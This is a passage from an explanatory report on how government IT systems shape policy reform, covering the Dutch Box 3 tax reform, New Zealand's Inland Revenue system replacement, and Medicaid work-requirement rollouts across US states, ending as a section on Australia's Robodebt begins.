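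His letter compares the plans before and after the rulings:

| Work on the income tax systems | Plan before June 2024 | Plan in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered repairs to Box 3 | None | Until summer 2026 |
| Replacing Cool:Gen | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2027 |
| New Box 3 tax | 2027 | Undecided, with room expected in 2028 |
| Relief for certain single-earner households | 2028 | 2028 |
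| Other structural changes | From tax year 2028 | From tax year 2029 |

Idsinga made an exception for the planned relief for single-earner households, even though it might delay the replacement of Cool:Gen a little further. He did so because another high court had ruled on the matter and the households were living below the official subsistence level. Any other structural change to income tax had to wait until tax year 2029 at the earliest. He wrote that parameter changes would remain possible throughout.

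### What parliament could still change

When members of parliament wanted to amend the bill, a later state secretary, Heijnen, explained the difference between parameter changes and structural changes. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (22 January 2026) defines parameters as existing amounts and percentages in the authority's systems. The bill had three: the tax rate, the amount of return exempt from tax, and the percentage used to tax an owner's own use of a property such as a holiday home. Most other amendments would be structural changes, and it was too late to make those for 2028.

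Parliament could therefore raise the rate for everyone by changing one number, but it could not add a higher rate for people with large returns because the software had only one bracket. Heijnen called adding a second bracket a major structural change and could not say when it would happen. It would have to compete with other work on the income tax systems, including changes for compulsory disability insurance for the self-employed.

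Some members wanted to keep an existing tax credit for green investments. This too was a structural change, although the credit was still in the law, because the authority had to program the new tax as a whole and its plans followed the bill, which dropped the credit. Developers were already working from a specification without the credit, so keeping it had become harder than abolishing it.

Another amendment would have let people set a loss against the previous year's gain and reclaim some of the tax. The bill only let them carry losses forward, so someone who made a large gain in 2028 and lost it all in 2029 would still pay tax on the gain and could deduct the loss only from future profits. Heijnen called this amendment a major structural change too.

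Members of parliament had little way to check these answers. One member first received an assessment of his amendment that differed from the final one on feasibility. The authority later replaced it, saying it had mistakenly sent him the wrong one. Officials produce more than 70 of these quick assessments a year. For an amendment to postpone tax when couples marry or divorce, they did not have time to find out whether a workaround could avoid a structural change, and Heijnen told parliament that the amendment was not feasible for 2028. Some of the amendments described to parliament as impossible may only have needed more investigation.

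Parameter changes have deadlines too. In its annual overview of which policies it can carry out, the Belastingdienst (2025) warned that staff prepare the next year's rates while parliament is still debating them, so they can't always include late amendments. Still, the Dutch system is much more flexible than the systems for the older British benefits, where even changing a rate could take months.

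### How urgent repairs postpone modernisation

Idsinga's letter describes a loop. A court or a government demands an urgent change to the tax. The people who can make it are also the ones replacing the old software, so the replacement falls behind. Meanwhile, some of the remaining experts retire or leave, and the next urgent change has to be made in the same old software with fewer people who understand it. Putting the urgent work first can be sensible each time, but doing so repeatedly keeps reform difficult.

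The delay of 9 to 12 months was not the first. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged in the written answers it sent with the letter (*Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg inzake de Kamerbrief Voortgang ICT Belastingdienst*) that changing priorities had repeatedly delayed modernisation, which was how the systems had become so outdated.

By 2025 the official principle was that new policy should not delay modernisation. But the authority reported in its overview for that year that a tax measure on passenger vehicles, planned for 2027, would again do so, setting back work on the payroll tax systems by three to six months.

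The loop has not stopped modernisation. In 2024 the authority had 658,000 working days of IT capacity and, judging by its breakdown, spent about 28 percent on modernisation and only about 10 percent on new legislation. Seven of the nine projects to replace Cool:Gen were on schedule that October, and in April 2025 the authority still expected to finish by the end of 2027. The shortage of Cool:Gen experts would then no longer be an obstacle, but the authority warned that a new maintenance backlog could build up within a few years if it didn't keep setting time aside.

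### What the delay costs

Each further year of delay costs the treasury about €2 billion, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. That is more than 140 times what the authority expected to spend on automating the new tax, so it's unlikely that anyone delayed the programming to save money. The lost revenue also makes the ministry's account more believable than that of its British counterpart, which saved the government money by leaving older benefits unchanged.

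Part of the loss probably comes from the temporary rules that followed the June 2024 rulings. Under these rules a taxpayer pays on the actual return if it is lower than the assumed one, and otherwise on the assumed return. Suppose two people each have €100,000, and the assumed return is €6,000. One earned €2,000 and the other €10,000:

| Rule | Taxable return of the first person | Taxable return of the second person | Total |
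|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed returns for everyone | €6,000 | €6,000 | €12,000 |
| Actual returns for everyone | €2,000 | €10,000 | €12,000 |
| Temporary rule | €2,000 | €6,000 | €8,000 |

The temporary rule protects the first person, as the court required, but the state cannot collect tax on the second person's extra €4,000. Investors with high returns therefore gain from the delay, and the rest of the public has to make up for the lost revenue through other taxes, lower public spending or more public debt.

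People with low returns have to calculate and document what they earned. When the tax authority tested its form for this, many people found the subject very complicated. The authority also expected the temporary rules to occupy the equivalent of 984 full-time staff in 2026. Private landlords have long complained about the current tax, and their association warned that another postponement could be disastrous for them, according to Nieuws.nl's *Uitstel box 3-hervorming funest voor verhuurders* (2026).

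### Objections that had nothing to do with Cool:Gen

The reform would have been difficult even with perfect software. In November 2024 the Council of State raised what it called weighty objections to the bill, expecting drastic consequences for citizens and the tax authority. It advised the government to reconsider the design and look at alternatives. The tax authority itself thought it would be almost impossible to recruit and train the extra staff in time, and expected worse service and too little supervision for the first three to five years.

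Much of this extra work consists of valuing assets, answering questions and checking returns by hand. The authority wanted to check at least 3 percent of the more complicated returns, or roughly 50,000 a year. A tax office that worked on paper would also have needed staff for this work, and probably many more of them, so a delay caused by the need for staff is not evidence that automation entrenches policy.

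People also disputed whether the bill was fair, because for most investments it taxed unrealised gains, meaning rises in the value of assets the owner has not sold. If an investor's shares rose from €100,000 to €130,000 during a year, she would owe tax on the €30,000 despite receiving no cash, and the shares might fall again before she sold them. Critics preferred a capital gains tax, which people pay only after a sale.

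The ministry's case for taxing gains every year was largely about revenue. Heijnen estimated in January 2026 that moving entirely to a capital gains tax would raise about €5 billion less over the first five years than the bill would, because people would pay later. Annual revenue would eventually be the same, but the state would never recover the earlier shortfall.

### The second redesign, in autumn 2026

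By September 2026 the bill had reached the Senate, and the opposition's criticism was threatening its passage. Darroch's *Cabinet set to postpone asset tax reform again to 2029* (2026) reported that Eelco Eerenberg, by then the state secretary, looked set to withdraw the bill and postpone the reform to 2029. Instead, the cabinet chose to amend it with a supplementary bill. The Eerste Kamer's *Mondeling overleg over box 3* (2026), the Senate's account of a meeting with ministers, set out the new plan to tax savings and shares under a capital gains tax from 2028 and extend it to all assets, including cryptocurrency, in 2030.

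Finance minister Eelco Heinen said the Senate would otherwise have rejected the bill, according to Nieuws.nl's *Heinen* (2026). Dagblad010's *Kabinet heeft nog geen vijfde van gemiste inkomsten box 3 gedekt* (2026) reports a ministry estimate that no longer taxing paper gains would cost €21.8 billion up to 2040. This cost of the redesign is separate from the annual cost of delay.

Politics caused this change of plan, but the computer systems affected the length of the delay. The authority had accepted a 2028 start only on the condition that parliament made no drastic changes to the bill, and replacing the way the bill taxed most investments was drastic. On 2 November, the Council of State reported in its *Advies over de Novelle uitbreiding vermogenswinstbelasting box 3* (2026) that the authority considered the supplementary bill unworkable for 2028. The Council advised the government to keep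 the current tax until 2030 and then switch once, because temporarily mixing two tax systems would require the equivalent of 252 full-time staff and cost about €31 million extra.

The cabinet rejected that advice and moved its target to 2029, but Heinen still did not rule out 2028. Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026) reports him saying that the authority also considered that year feasible and that the main difficulty was at the banks, which have to supply the data. That is hard to reconcile with the Council's account, published the day before, of the authority's assessment. Eerenberg asked members of parliament not to rework the bill any further, and Nieuws.nl's *Box 3-wet ingewikkeld* (2026) reports his warning that more changes did not fit a process driven by speed.

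The Eerste Kamer's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst over novelle box 3* (2026) summarises a Senate hearing held on 24 November. Bernard Devilee, who runs the authority's Box 3 programme, called 2029 realistic if the government resolved the problems that banks and tax advisers had raised. The authority would have to build two systems and then convert them in 2030. The banks' association said that its members needed the detailed rules in good time, because they would have to record the right data for millions of accounts from the first day of the tax year. They had already done much of the preparation for the original bill and now faced another large round of changes. Such a reform therefore depends on private companies' software as well as the government's.

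Other reforms are still waiting. As of October 2024, other structural changes to income tax could not take effect before tax year 2029. In 2026, Eerenberg told parliament that Box 3 and a few other tax changes would take up nearly all the authority's newly available IT capacity for the next two years. Nieuws.nl's *ICT Belastingdienst overbelast door box 3 tot 2029* (2026) quotes him as saying that there would next be significant capacity for other changes in 2029, although he expected the authority to be working on the next stage of Box 3 by then.

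The Senate's finance committee has put the supplementary bill forward for debate on 14 and 15 December 2026, provided the government answers its questions in time, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Nieuws uit de commissies van 1 december 2026* (2026). A working group on carrying out the reform is to start on 15 December.

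## New Zealand's tax agency: a replaced system and faster reform

Between 2017 and 2021, Inland Revenue, New Zealand's tax agency, replaced its 1980s mainframe system with a commercial package. The Dutch tax office is still working on a similar replacement. Governments in New Zealand have since introduced new payments and tax rules within weeks or months. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that automation entrenches policy, because reform seems to have sped up even though the agency became more automated during these years.

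### What the old system held back

The old system, FIRST, was a COBOL mainframe. By 2013 it had about 6,000 programs and 50 million lines of code, according to interest.co.nz's *Major project update Inland Revenue Department reaches key stage next month*. Over two decades the agency's work had grown from nine tax products to 42 services, including student loans, child support and KiwiSaver, a retirement savings scheme. The agency told potential suppliers that its systems were less cohesive because it had often built them quickly to meet new demands. Peter Dunne, the revenue minister until June 2013, said the revenue system was "at capacity".

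Child support reform shows how this affected policy. Inland Revenue calculates what separated parents owe and collects it. The formula dated from 1991 and assumed that only the paying parent earned an income. In 2013 parliament passed a new formula that counted both parents' incomes and recognised shared care when a parent had the child for at least 28 percent of nights, down from 40 percent. This was a structural change because the agency needed information about receiving parents that the old formula had not used.

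The reform was due in April 2013. The NZ Herald reported that the agency told MPs to delay the formula until April 2014 because its computers could not handle it. In December 2013 the next revenue minister, Todd McClay, announced another year's delay. In his statement, he blamed the complexity of the reform and did not mention the computers (Inland Revenue, *Govt recommends deferred application date for child support reforms*, 2013).

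Meanwhile the estimated cost rose from $30 million in 2011 to $120 million in 2012 and $210 million in 2014 (all amounts are in New Zealand dollars). Inland Revenue's *Review of child support scheme reform* (2014) describes the options officials considered. Waiting for the new computer system might have delayed the reform by up to ten years, while child support debt, already more than $3 billion, kept growing. Officials recommended repealing parts of the act before they took effect. One would have counted income held in trusts and companies, and another would have credited parents for costs they paid directly, such as school fees. Officials thought both would help too few people to justify the expense. Parliament amended the act in early 2015, which brought the estimate down to $163 million.

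The old software was only partly responsible. MPs had changed the bill after work on the new scheme had begun, and most of the last cost increase came from depreciation and capital charges that the 2012 estimate had understated. Newstalk ZB's *Another government IT blowout* reports that the prime minister, John Key, pointed to the outdated system. Clayton Cosgrove, the opposition's revenue spokesman, asked in the NZ Herald whether the agency was using its old computers as "an alibi". The agency had a motive to stress their faults, because it wanted $1.5 billion for a programme that included new computers.

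### Six releases in under five years

The government agreed to fund the replacement in November 2015. It expected to spend up to $1.7 billion over ten years, including running costs. The business case promised that the time and cost of implementing policy changes would be "markedly reduced", according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Inland Revenue Department* (2020).

The agency bought a tax package called GenTax from the American company Fast Enterprises and named its version START. New Zealand's entry in the OECD's *Inventory of Tax Technology Initiatives* lists buying a package and not customising it among the three main reasons for the programme's success. Custom code makes a package harder to update, and decades of additions had made FIRST hard to change. But an agency that won't adapt a package to the country's rules may have to change its own processes, or the legislature may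 have to change the rules. Parliament passed an act in 2016 to prepare for the new system, and the government simplified policy as each tax or payment moved across.

| Release | What moved to START |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | Goods and services tax |
| April 2018 | Several other taxes |
| April 2019 | Income tax and the first social policy scheme |
| April 2020 | KiwiSaver and student loans |
| March 2021 | Paid parental leave and some smaller schemes |
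| October 2021 | Child support |

The agency had to run both systems for more than four years, which the OECD entry lists as one of the hardest parts of the programme. Wright (2022) explains in *Behind the scenes with Inland Revenue's transformation* that FIRST still held the master customer record until a late release, and staff switched it off only in November 2021. A presentation by Inland Revenue (2023) shows that the risk of system failure rose during this period before it fell. The April 2019 release alone moved 19.7 million accounts, and the switch took 185 hours, or nearly eight days.

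The pandemic created the same conflict between urgent policy and modernisation that has repeatedly set back the Dutch. Inland Revenue split its final stage into two releases to free staff for emergency schemes, but it finished only slightly later than planned. Multi-year funding probably helped, since managers did not have to make a new case for each phase. The agency also concluded that it could not realistically stop halfway, because it would be left paying for two systems.

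### Ten days to launch a loan scheme

The new system sped up policy before the old one was gone. On 12 May 2020, when child support still ran on FIRST, the agency launched a scheme that lent money to small businesses hit by the pandemic. Inland Revenue's *Follow-up on audit of Benefits Management for the Business Transformation Programme* (2022), a letter to the Auditor-General's office, says this took 39 working days from the decision to begin preparing, and 10 days from the government's confirmation of its plans. Other schemes followed:

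| Scheme | Time from announcement or decision to launch |
|---|---|
| Small business loans | 10 days |
| Loss carry-back for businesses | 18 days |
| Resurgence support payment for businesses | 70 days |
| Cost of Living Payment | 112 days |
| FamilyBoost childcare payment | 98 days until it took effect, about six months until families could claim |

The agency's presentation gives 45 days for the resurgence payment, which matches the dates in its letter only if the agency counted working days. Loss carry-back, which lets a business deduct a loss from an earlier year's profit, resembles the wealth tax amendment that the Dutch ministry considered too large a change for 2028.

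Inland Revenue attributes the speed to "established design patterns" in START. Developers can build a new scheme by reusing the system's existing parts for registering people, paying them and letting them log in. Automatic checks also screened applications before any money went out, and stopped about 150,000 applications for the loans and the resurgence payment.

FamilyBoost refunds part of what parents pay for early childhood education. The government announced it on 25 March 2024, introduced the bill on 30 May and had it enacted by 4 June. The scheme applied to fees paid from 1 July, and families could claim from October. Inland Revenue was changing income tax thresholds at the same time. The accounting firm RSM (2024) reported that the government moved that change from 1 July to 31 July so that payroll companies could update their software. In its published lessons from the programme,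 Inland Revenue warns that shifting work to partners makes the speed of an agency's changes depend on them.

### How far to trust the agency's record

Inland Revenue set numerical targets for most of the programme's benefits, but it measured the speed and cost of policy change only through case studies, which it wrote itself. The Treasury and ministers had agreed to this. Inland Revenue had completed four of these case studies by April 2022. In a later one, included in *Tracking the outcomes of the transformation programme*, it wrote that annual changes now take "a much shorter period of time" but gave no times or costs. In its final results, Inland Revenue marked the FamilyBoost case study "target achieved", although the case study had no numerical target.

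Where the agency had numbers, it met seven of its ten targets in the final year. Two of the three it missed concerned small firms, which were supposed to save 18 hours a year on tax compliance but reported saving four. The firms mentioned keeping up with changes to the tax and benefit rules as one difficulty, so some of the work created by frequent reform may have moved from the agency to the people who have to follow the rules.

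In 2020 the Auditor-General judged the agency's reporting on the programme's benefits reliable and its methods robust. But the auditors did not examine the programme's costs or the policy decisions behind it, and they said nobody could be certain it was value for money until the agency had measured the final benefits. They finished their fieldwork before the pandemic, so they could not check the figures for the emergency schemes.

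The Auditor-General was later more critical of the agency's handling of the 2022 Cost of Living Payment, which had no application form. START made it possible to pay people quickly, but the agency still had to determine who qualified. It relied on income data it already held, and some of the money went to ineligible people. Newshub's *Cost of living payment* (2022) quotes the Auditor-General as saying that "good stewardship of public money required greater care", and lists among the concerns that speed had taken priority over accuracy. Before the second and third payments, the agency added checks, such as looking for people who logged in from overseas.

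Comparing the two-year delay to child support with the ten days for the loan scheme would be misleading. The loan scheme started with no existing customers, while officials expected the child support reform to change what about 133,000 parents paid or received, and most paying parents were already in debt. The case studies also over-represent urgent schemes, which get the most staff and attention.

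The agency's own planning rule offers a fairer comparison. In 2014 officials said that changes to the child support rules should ideally become law eight months to a year before they took effect, so that there was time to change and test the systems. FamilyBoost became law less than four weeks before it took effect and less than four months before the first claims. Developers had started before the bill passed, and FamilyBoost is simpler than child support, but such a large difference is hard to explain without the new software. In the annual report by Inland Revenue (2025), the agency's commissioner also credited the new systems for the quick introduction of FamilyBoost and the tax changes.

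START was still fairly new when it produced these results. FIRST had also absorbed new policies quickly, and the resulting layers made it hard to change. If future governments demand exceptions that the standard package can't handle, START could become hard to change too.

### Why parents had to send in invoices

FamilyBoost was quick partly because ministers gave up some of what they wanted. Before the election, the National Party had promised to reimburse families every fortnight. Officials said this needed a system linking fees to childcare centres and household incomes, which would take two to three years to build, according to the NZ Herald's *Christopher Luxon holds post-Cabinet press conference*. New Zealand holds a general election every three years, so a government that chose fortnightly payments might have lost office before it could launch them.

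The agency instead adapted software it already used for Working for Families, a set of family tax credits, and for a tax credit for donations. Parents upload invoices to their online tax account and claim a refund every three months. Under the original rules, a family that paid $300 a week in fees could reclaim a quarter of that if its income was no more than $140,000 a year. It paid $3,900 over the three months before it got $975 back.

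Inland Revenue's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024), the official analysis of the options, describes a fuller version in which childcare centres would send fee information to the government. This version would have been largely automated but might not have started until 2026. The main obstacle was missing fee data rather than START. The education ministry knew which children attended but not what their parents paid, and the social development ministry had fee records, collected by hand, for only about 35,000 recipients of another subsidy. The centres would also have had to update their own software.

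Ministers had already specified that Inland Revenue would run the scheme and pay parents directly, starting by 1 July. With more time, officials would have considered subsidising childcare centres, controlling their prices or giving the job to another agency. The statement doesn't explain why ministers chose Inland Revenue, but ministers may well give policies to an agency that can deliver them quickly, even if another agency would run them better.

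Officials also warned that the "basic refund model will become entrenched" and that nobody would ever design a replacement. Low uptake in the first year gave ministers a reason to reconsider the model. By June 2025 the scheme had paid about $50 million to 59,747 families. The government had budgeted roughly $131 million for those three quarterly payments and expected to reach up to 100,000 families. The invoices were probably not the main cause of the shortfall. In *Regulatory Impact Statement Options to expand FamilyBoost*, officials explained that the forecast had assumed every eligible family would claim, including those with little or nothing to pay. Most complaints were about the income limits. All ten customers in a small survey had finished the claim within five minutes, though the survey could not include parents who had never tried to claim.

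Ministers wanted changes that would apply to fees paid from 1 July 2025, so officials considered only adjustments to the existing scheme and again noted a "risk of entrenchment". These adjustments were still substantial. Two of the options would have introduced different refund rates for different incomes, whereas the Dutch tax office could not promise a date for a second tax bracket. Ministers preferred to raise the income limit and the refund rate. The review did not cover paying childcare centres directly, which would have spared parents the wait for a refund.

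A flexible system therefore steers reform towards what it already does. When ministers can improve the existing scheme in a few months but would need years to replace it, they have good reason to keep improving it, even if they would have chosen a different scheme at the start. This effect is weaker than the one FIRST had on child support. START did not make the fuller version of FamilyBoost harder to build, and the old system is unlikely to have delivered it sooner. The quick version made the fuller one less urgent, and the government's deadlines did at least as much as the software to keep it off the agenda.

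By September 2025, more than 67,000 families had received money, according to the National Party's *Families to get extra help with ECE costs* (2025). By then, the government had asked officials to explore a more automated process as a longer-term improvement.

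## Medicaid work requirements: changing the rules in dozens of state systems at once

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, has a separate eligibility system in each state, whereas New Zealand had only one tax agency's software to replace. Congress passed a law in July 2025 that requires most states, starting in January 2027, to stop covering certain adults who can't show that they work, study or volunteer. Dozens of states therefore had eighteen months to make the same structural change in different software.

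### Who runs the systems and who pays to change them

The federal government and the states jointly fund Medicaid. Congress sets the main rules and a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), fills in the details, but the states decide who qualifies. Private companies often build and run the software that states use to do this, under contracts routinely worth hundreds of millions of dollars (Pradhan and Liss, 2026, *Trump’s Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems*).

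When the rules change, state officials write down what the software must now do, and the contractor estimates the work and the price. If the existing contract doesn't cover the work, the two sides can agree on a change order that adds the new tasks and the money for them. Otherwise the state invites bids for a new contract. A state that wants federal money also has to send CMS a plan. Colorado sent its plan in October 2025 and got approval a month later, but it then needed the legislature, which sat from January to May 2026, to provide the state's share. Colorado's Medicaid director said in a sworn statement that changes to eligibility systems typically take 12 months. Her statement is one of many in Klunder's *Declaration of Nita K. Klunder* (2026), a court filing by states that sued over the federal rules.

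An Associated Press analysis of budget projections from more than 25 states put the likely cost of new technology and extra staff above $1 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's Medicaid work mandates are meant to save money* carried the analysis in March 2026, and most of these estimates come from it:

| State | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Missouri | $32 million for technology, plus $12.5 million for about 120 staff over the next year |
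| Maryland | More than $32 million |
| Kentucky | More than $46 million |
| Colorado | More than $51 million |
| Arizona | $65 million, with 150 extra staff |
| California | About $78 million for system changes alone, as of June |

The figures aren't strictly comparable because states counted different things. Arkansas expected hardly any extra cost, since an existing contract could cover many of the changes. Georgia, which already had a work requirement under a federal waiver, spent more than $54 million on administration from 2021 to early 2025, twice what it spent on medical care for the people enrolled. Almost all of the administrative spending went to changes to its eligibility system.

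The federal government pays up to 90 percent of the cost of developing eligibility systems, 75 percent of the cost of maintaining them and half of most other administrative costs. If all of Missouri's $32 million qualifies for the 90 percent rate, the state will pay $3.2 million. This makes large changes affordable for states but gives them less reason to bargain with contractors. At that rate, Missouri would save only $100,000 if a contractor cut its price by $1 million.

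### The contractors' discounts

At least ten companies that already supported the states' eligibility systems agreed to discount their services for the new requirements. In February 2026 a CMS official told states that the companies had pledged more than $600 million in free and discounted products and services.

States in a hurry had good reason to accept. A contractor that already knows the code can start sooner than a newcomer, and competitive bidding might take months. But a free product still needs maintenance after launch, and the company that wrote it will usually be best placed to provide it. When the state later wants to change an exemption, a rival would have to learn the code or replace it, so the contractor that offered a discount in 2026 could charge more for the change.

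How much this matters depends on the contract terms. A state that owns the code and has agreed in advance on an hourly rate for later changes is in a much stronger position than one that only rents the product. The $600 million figure also doesn't show whether states got a good deal, because the value of a discount depends on what the company would otherwise have charged.

### What the software has to find out

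The new requirement applies to adults aged 19 to 64 who have Medicaid through the expansion that most states adopted under the 2010 Affordable Care Act. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026) counts 43 states where it applies, including the District of Columbia and two states with partial expansions. About 18.5 million people could have to prove that they meet the requirement or qualify for an exemption.

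They can meet it with 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, or by studying at least half-time. They can also combine activities or earn a specified monthly income. Exemptions cover people caring for children under 14 and those who are "medically frail", and states can excuse people during a short-term hardship. Each part needs information that an eligibility system may not have:

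| What the state must establish | New data | New logic |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours of activity | Hours from employers, gig-work companies and charities | Add hours from different activities |
| Half-time study | College enrolment records | Accept enrolment instead of hours |
| Care for a child under 14 | Who looks after the child | Exempt the carer before asking about work |
| Medical frailty | Diagnoses and treatment | Decide which conditions count |
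| Short-term hardship | Hospital stays, local disasters and unemployment | Excuse only the months affected |
| Eligibility twice a year | Fresh information every six months | Give these adults a different renewal date from other members |

Most states had never collected information about recipients' jobs or education, and no database of volunteers exists. Where data existed, states had to connect them to their systems. California planned to check college enrolment through a national database, but its September 2026 software release was "already at capacity", so the connection had to wait in the implementation queue until February 2027, after the requirement takes effect. A CMS official reported the capacity problem in a summary of a meeting in May, before California sued, which makes it better evidence than a complaint in a lawsuit.

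The twice-yearly checks apply only to adults in the expansion group. States previously could not check these adults more than once in 12 months, according to *CMS Guidance on WFTCL Eligibility Redeterminations* (Kozminski, 2026). A mother might need a check every six months while her children keep their yearly one, so states have to change the software to treat members of one household separately, as well as change the interval from twelve months to six.

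Many state systems had already failed at this. Since 2014, federal rules had required states to renew each person's coverage automatically if data the state already held showed that the person still qualified. Some systems made that decision for the whole household instead. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so a state might have had enough information to renew a child but not the parent. The software then sent the family a form, and if nobody returned it, the child lost coverage too.

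CMS drew attention to the error in August 2023, after states resumed the renewals they had paused during the pandemic. The next month it announced that 30 systems, including the District of Columbia's, had the error and that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. It told the affected states to stop removing people in this situation over missing paperwork until they had fixed the problem. For years, the software in more than half the country had applied a different rule from the one in law. No legislature had chosen the household version, and the result would have looked to an individual family like an ordinary penalty for not returning a form.

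### Building before the rules arrived

Congress gave CMS until June 2026 to write the detailed rules, only seven months before the requirement was due to start. States could not wait that long, so California began work in August 2025 and completed its design on 8 May 2026 so that it could test the software over the summer and install it on 21 September. The letter explaining the requirement had to go out by the end of August, but it needed a final draft by 2 March because the state had to test it with readers and translate it into 19 languages.

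In the meantime, states relied on presentations and calls from CMS. In November 2025, CMS told them to expect that they could identify medically frail people from medical claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals submit. This method was well suited to automation. Arizona planned to make a list of diagnosis codes and have its software exempt anyone whose claims contained one of them, without that person having to send in anything.

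The final version, CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), issued on 1 June, added that a person's condition must significantly impair their ability to meet the requirement. States generally could not rely on a diagnosis code alone. Two people with the same diagnosis may differ greatly in how much they can work, and treatment bills usually don't record this. This one added clause removed the assumption on which states had built the automatic exemption.

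In a statement in the Klunder filing, Arizona's Medicaid agency said the state would have to create a new list of conditions and set a threshold of impairment for each. It would also need a way to review unlisted conditions and a process for doctors to certify how a condition limited their patient. The agency put the extra cost above $16 million, but it was too late to request the money because the state budget had become law on 13 June. To install the software in December, the agency had to settle nearly all the software's requirements by 30 July.

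Some of the work would also move from the computer to patients and doctors. Arizona estimated that the requirement would apply to 250,000 people and that about 72,000 of them lacked enough medical claims for an automatic exemption under the new rule. At a workshop in May, 75 leaders from the state's health plans, hospitals and other providers had all agreed that it wasn't feasible to ask doctors for paperwork on hundreds of thousands of people.

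Colorado had to discard software for the hardship exemption because it used an applicant's current month, as Medicaid usually does, while the new rules were based on the months before the application. State officials had also written yes-or-no questions to identify medically frail applicants, since software can process those answers automatically. CMS told them verbally that such questions would not be enough.

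These states wanted a court to block parts of the rules, so they had reason to stress the difficulties. Many also objected to the policy itself, which they expected would cause eligible people to lose coverage. California had warned CMS in late May that a major change of direction could delay its work by 18 to 24 months. That forecast supported its case, and nobody has been able to test it. But the dates of the guidance and the rules are documented, and Pradhan and Liss report that consultants advising states also expected the rules to force costly rework.

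Much of the trouble came from the order in which the government acted. Caseworkers could have started with the law's general definition, but software developers had to wait for the details or guess them.

From January 2028, the June rules further limit when people can simply declare that they qualify. Arizona said it had to start preparing for this change while still building the 2027 version. It said both projects would compete for staff and money with its mainframe replacement, which it had been planning for almost a decade. The Dutch tax authority faced the same conflict between urgent changes and modernisation.

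### Six more months

A federal judge in Boston struck down the new definition of medical frailty on 29 October, according to LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people. Two weeks later CMS offered states an optional "hold harmless period" until 30 June 2027. States that take it must still check whether people meet the requirement, but they won't refuse or remove anyone solely for failing it. CMS described the period as time to modernise systems and improve processes before enforcement begins. Nather and Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump administration delays Medicaid work requirements by six months*, note that state officials had warned they weren't ready.

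By 20 November, four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to use the delay (Casolo, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, 2026). Ten days later, about a dozen did (Associated Press, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements despite states' option to delay*, 2026). States have until 11 December to decide. Iowa declined the extra time and had scheduled its requirement for 1 December. Some other states had started theirs earlier.

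Whether a state takes the delay doesn't reliably show how good its software is. An executive at Conduent, a contractor for several states, said that many states were prepared and that some were vulnerable because of decades-old systems or outdated plans. But California and Connecticut had both joined the lawsuit against the rules, so they may also have welcomed a delay because they disliked the policy. Iowa's refusal doesn't prove that its system works well either, since a state can launch on time and still make many mistakes.

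The states' systems probably contributed to the delay, though CMS may have had other reasons for its offer. The court ruling had just removed a definition that states were trying to program, and the president's party had lost the midterm elections earlier that month. But the administration had a financial reason to enforce the work requirement on time. Supporters expect it to cut $300 billion from the programme over a decade, an average of $2.5 billion a month, though the first months would probably save much less. The administration was also unlikely to exaggerate difficulties that its own late rules had made worse.

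States also have a financial reason for caution. From October 2029, the federal government will penalise those that make too many payment errors. Colorado estimated that each tenth of a percentage point above the permitted 3 percent error rate could cost it $9 million. The audit that determines Colorado's error rate will cover decisions from July 2027, the month after the hold harmless period ends.

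So far the software has delayed enforcement by up to six months in some states, but it has not stopped the reform, which is meant to be permanent. The president and Congress wanted it, the expected savings were hundreds of times larger than the cost of the technology, and federal money covered most of the programming. A less popular reform with a smaller budget might not have survived the same difficulties. During the delay, people who can't produce the paperwork keep their insurance, which is the part of the old policy that matters most to recipients. KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) makes the same point about people who would have lost coverage because they could not navigate the process.

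An unprepared agency can also take a reform further than legislators intended, instead of preserving the old policy. The same law extended an existing work requirement in SNAP, the federal programme that helps people buy groceries. The number of people using SNAP fell by 14 percent between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than the Congressional Budget Office had predicted. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials attributed to their difficulties implementing the new requirements. When claimants must prove that they qualify, an agency that can't process the proof may remove people whom the legislature meant to keep.

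### What repeal would involve

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and want to reverse the Medicaid changes. President Trump could veto a repeal, but if this Congress or a later one succeeds, the states would have to change their systems again.

Part of that work could be quick. California planned to install its software in September and activate it on 1 January, and software that can be activated separately may be just as easy to turn off. States that take the hold harmless period also need a way to run the check and keep people insured whatever the result. They could use the same arrangement on the day a repeal takes effect, so stopping the loss of coverage could require little more than changing a parameter.

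Removing the rest would take longer. States would have to rewrite application forms and letters, return millions of people to yearly renewals and decide what to do about cases already in progress. They would also still have contracts for employment data they no longer needed and staff they had hired to check documents. If the repeal came while developers were preparing the 2028 rules, some of that work would be wasted.

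Congress might create more programming work by softening the requirement than by abolishing it. In a well-designed system, cutting the 80 hours to 60, or exempting parents of children under 18 instead of 14, would mean changing a stored number. But exempting people who live too far from any suitable job would require a definition of a suitable job and data on where those jobs are. States would need another round of federal guidance, change orders and testing, probably with the same contractors.

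For this reason, legislators in a hurry may prefer to suspend the check and leave the code in place. That would protect recipients sooner but make it easier for a later Congress to bring the requirement back.

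## Robodebt: an unlawful rule that software introduced and kept in force

Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to calculate welfare debts by a method that the law did not allow, whereas in the earlier cases the software lagged behind changes in the law. The government used the unlawful method from 2015 until November 2019. Mortgage Business, covering the findings of a later public inquiry, reported that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (all amounts are in Australian dollars).

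The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed and ran the scheme. A separate policy department, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for the rules on who was entitled to benefits.

### How an average became a debt

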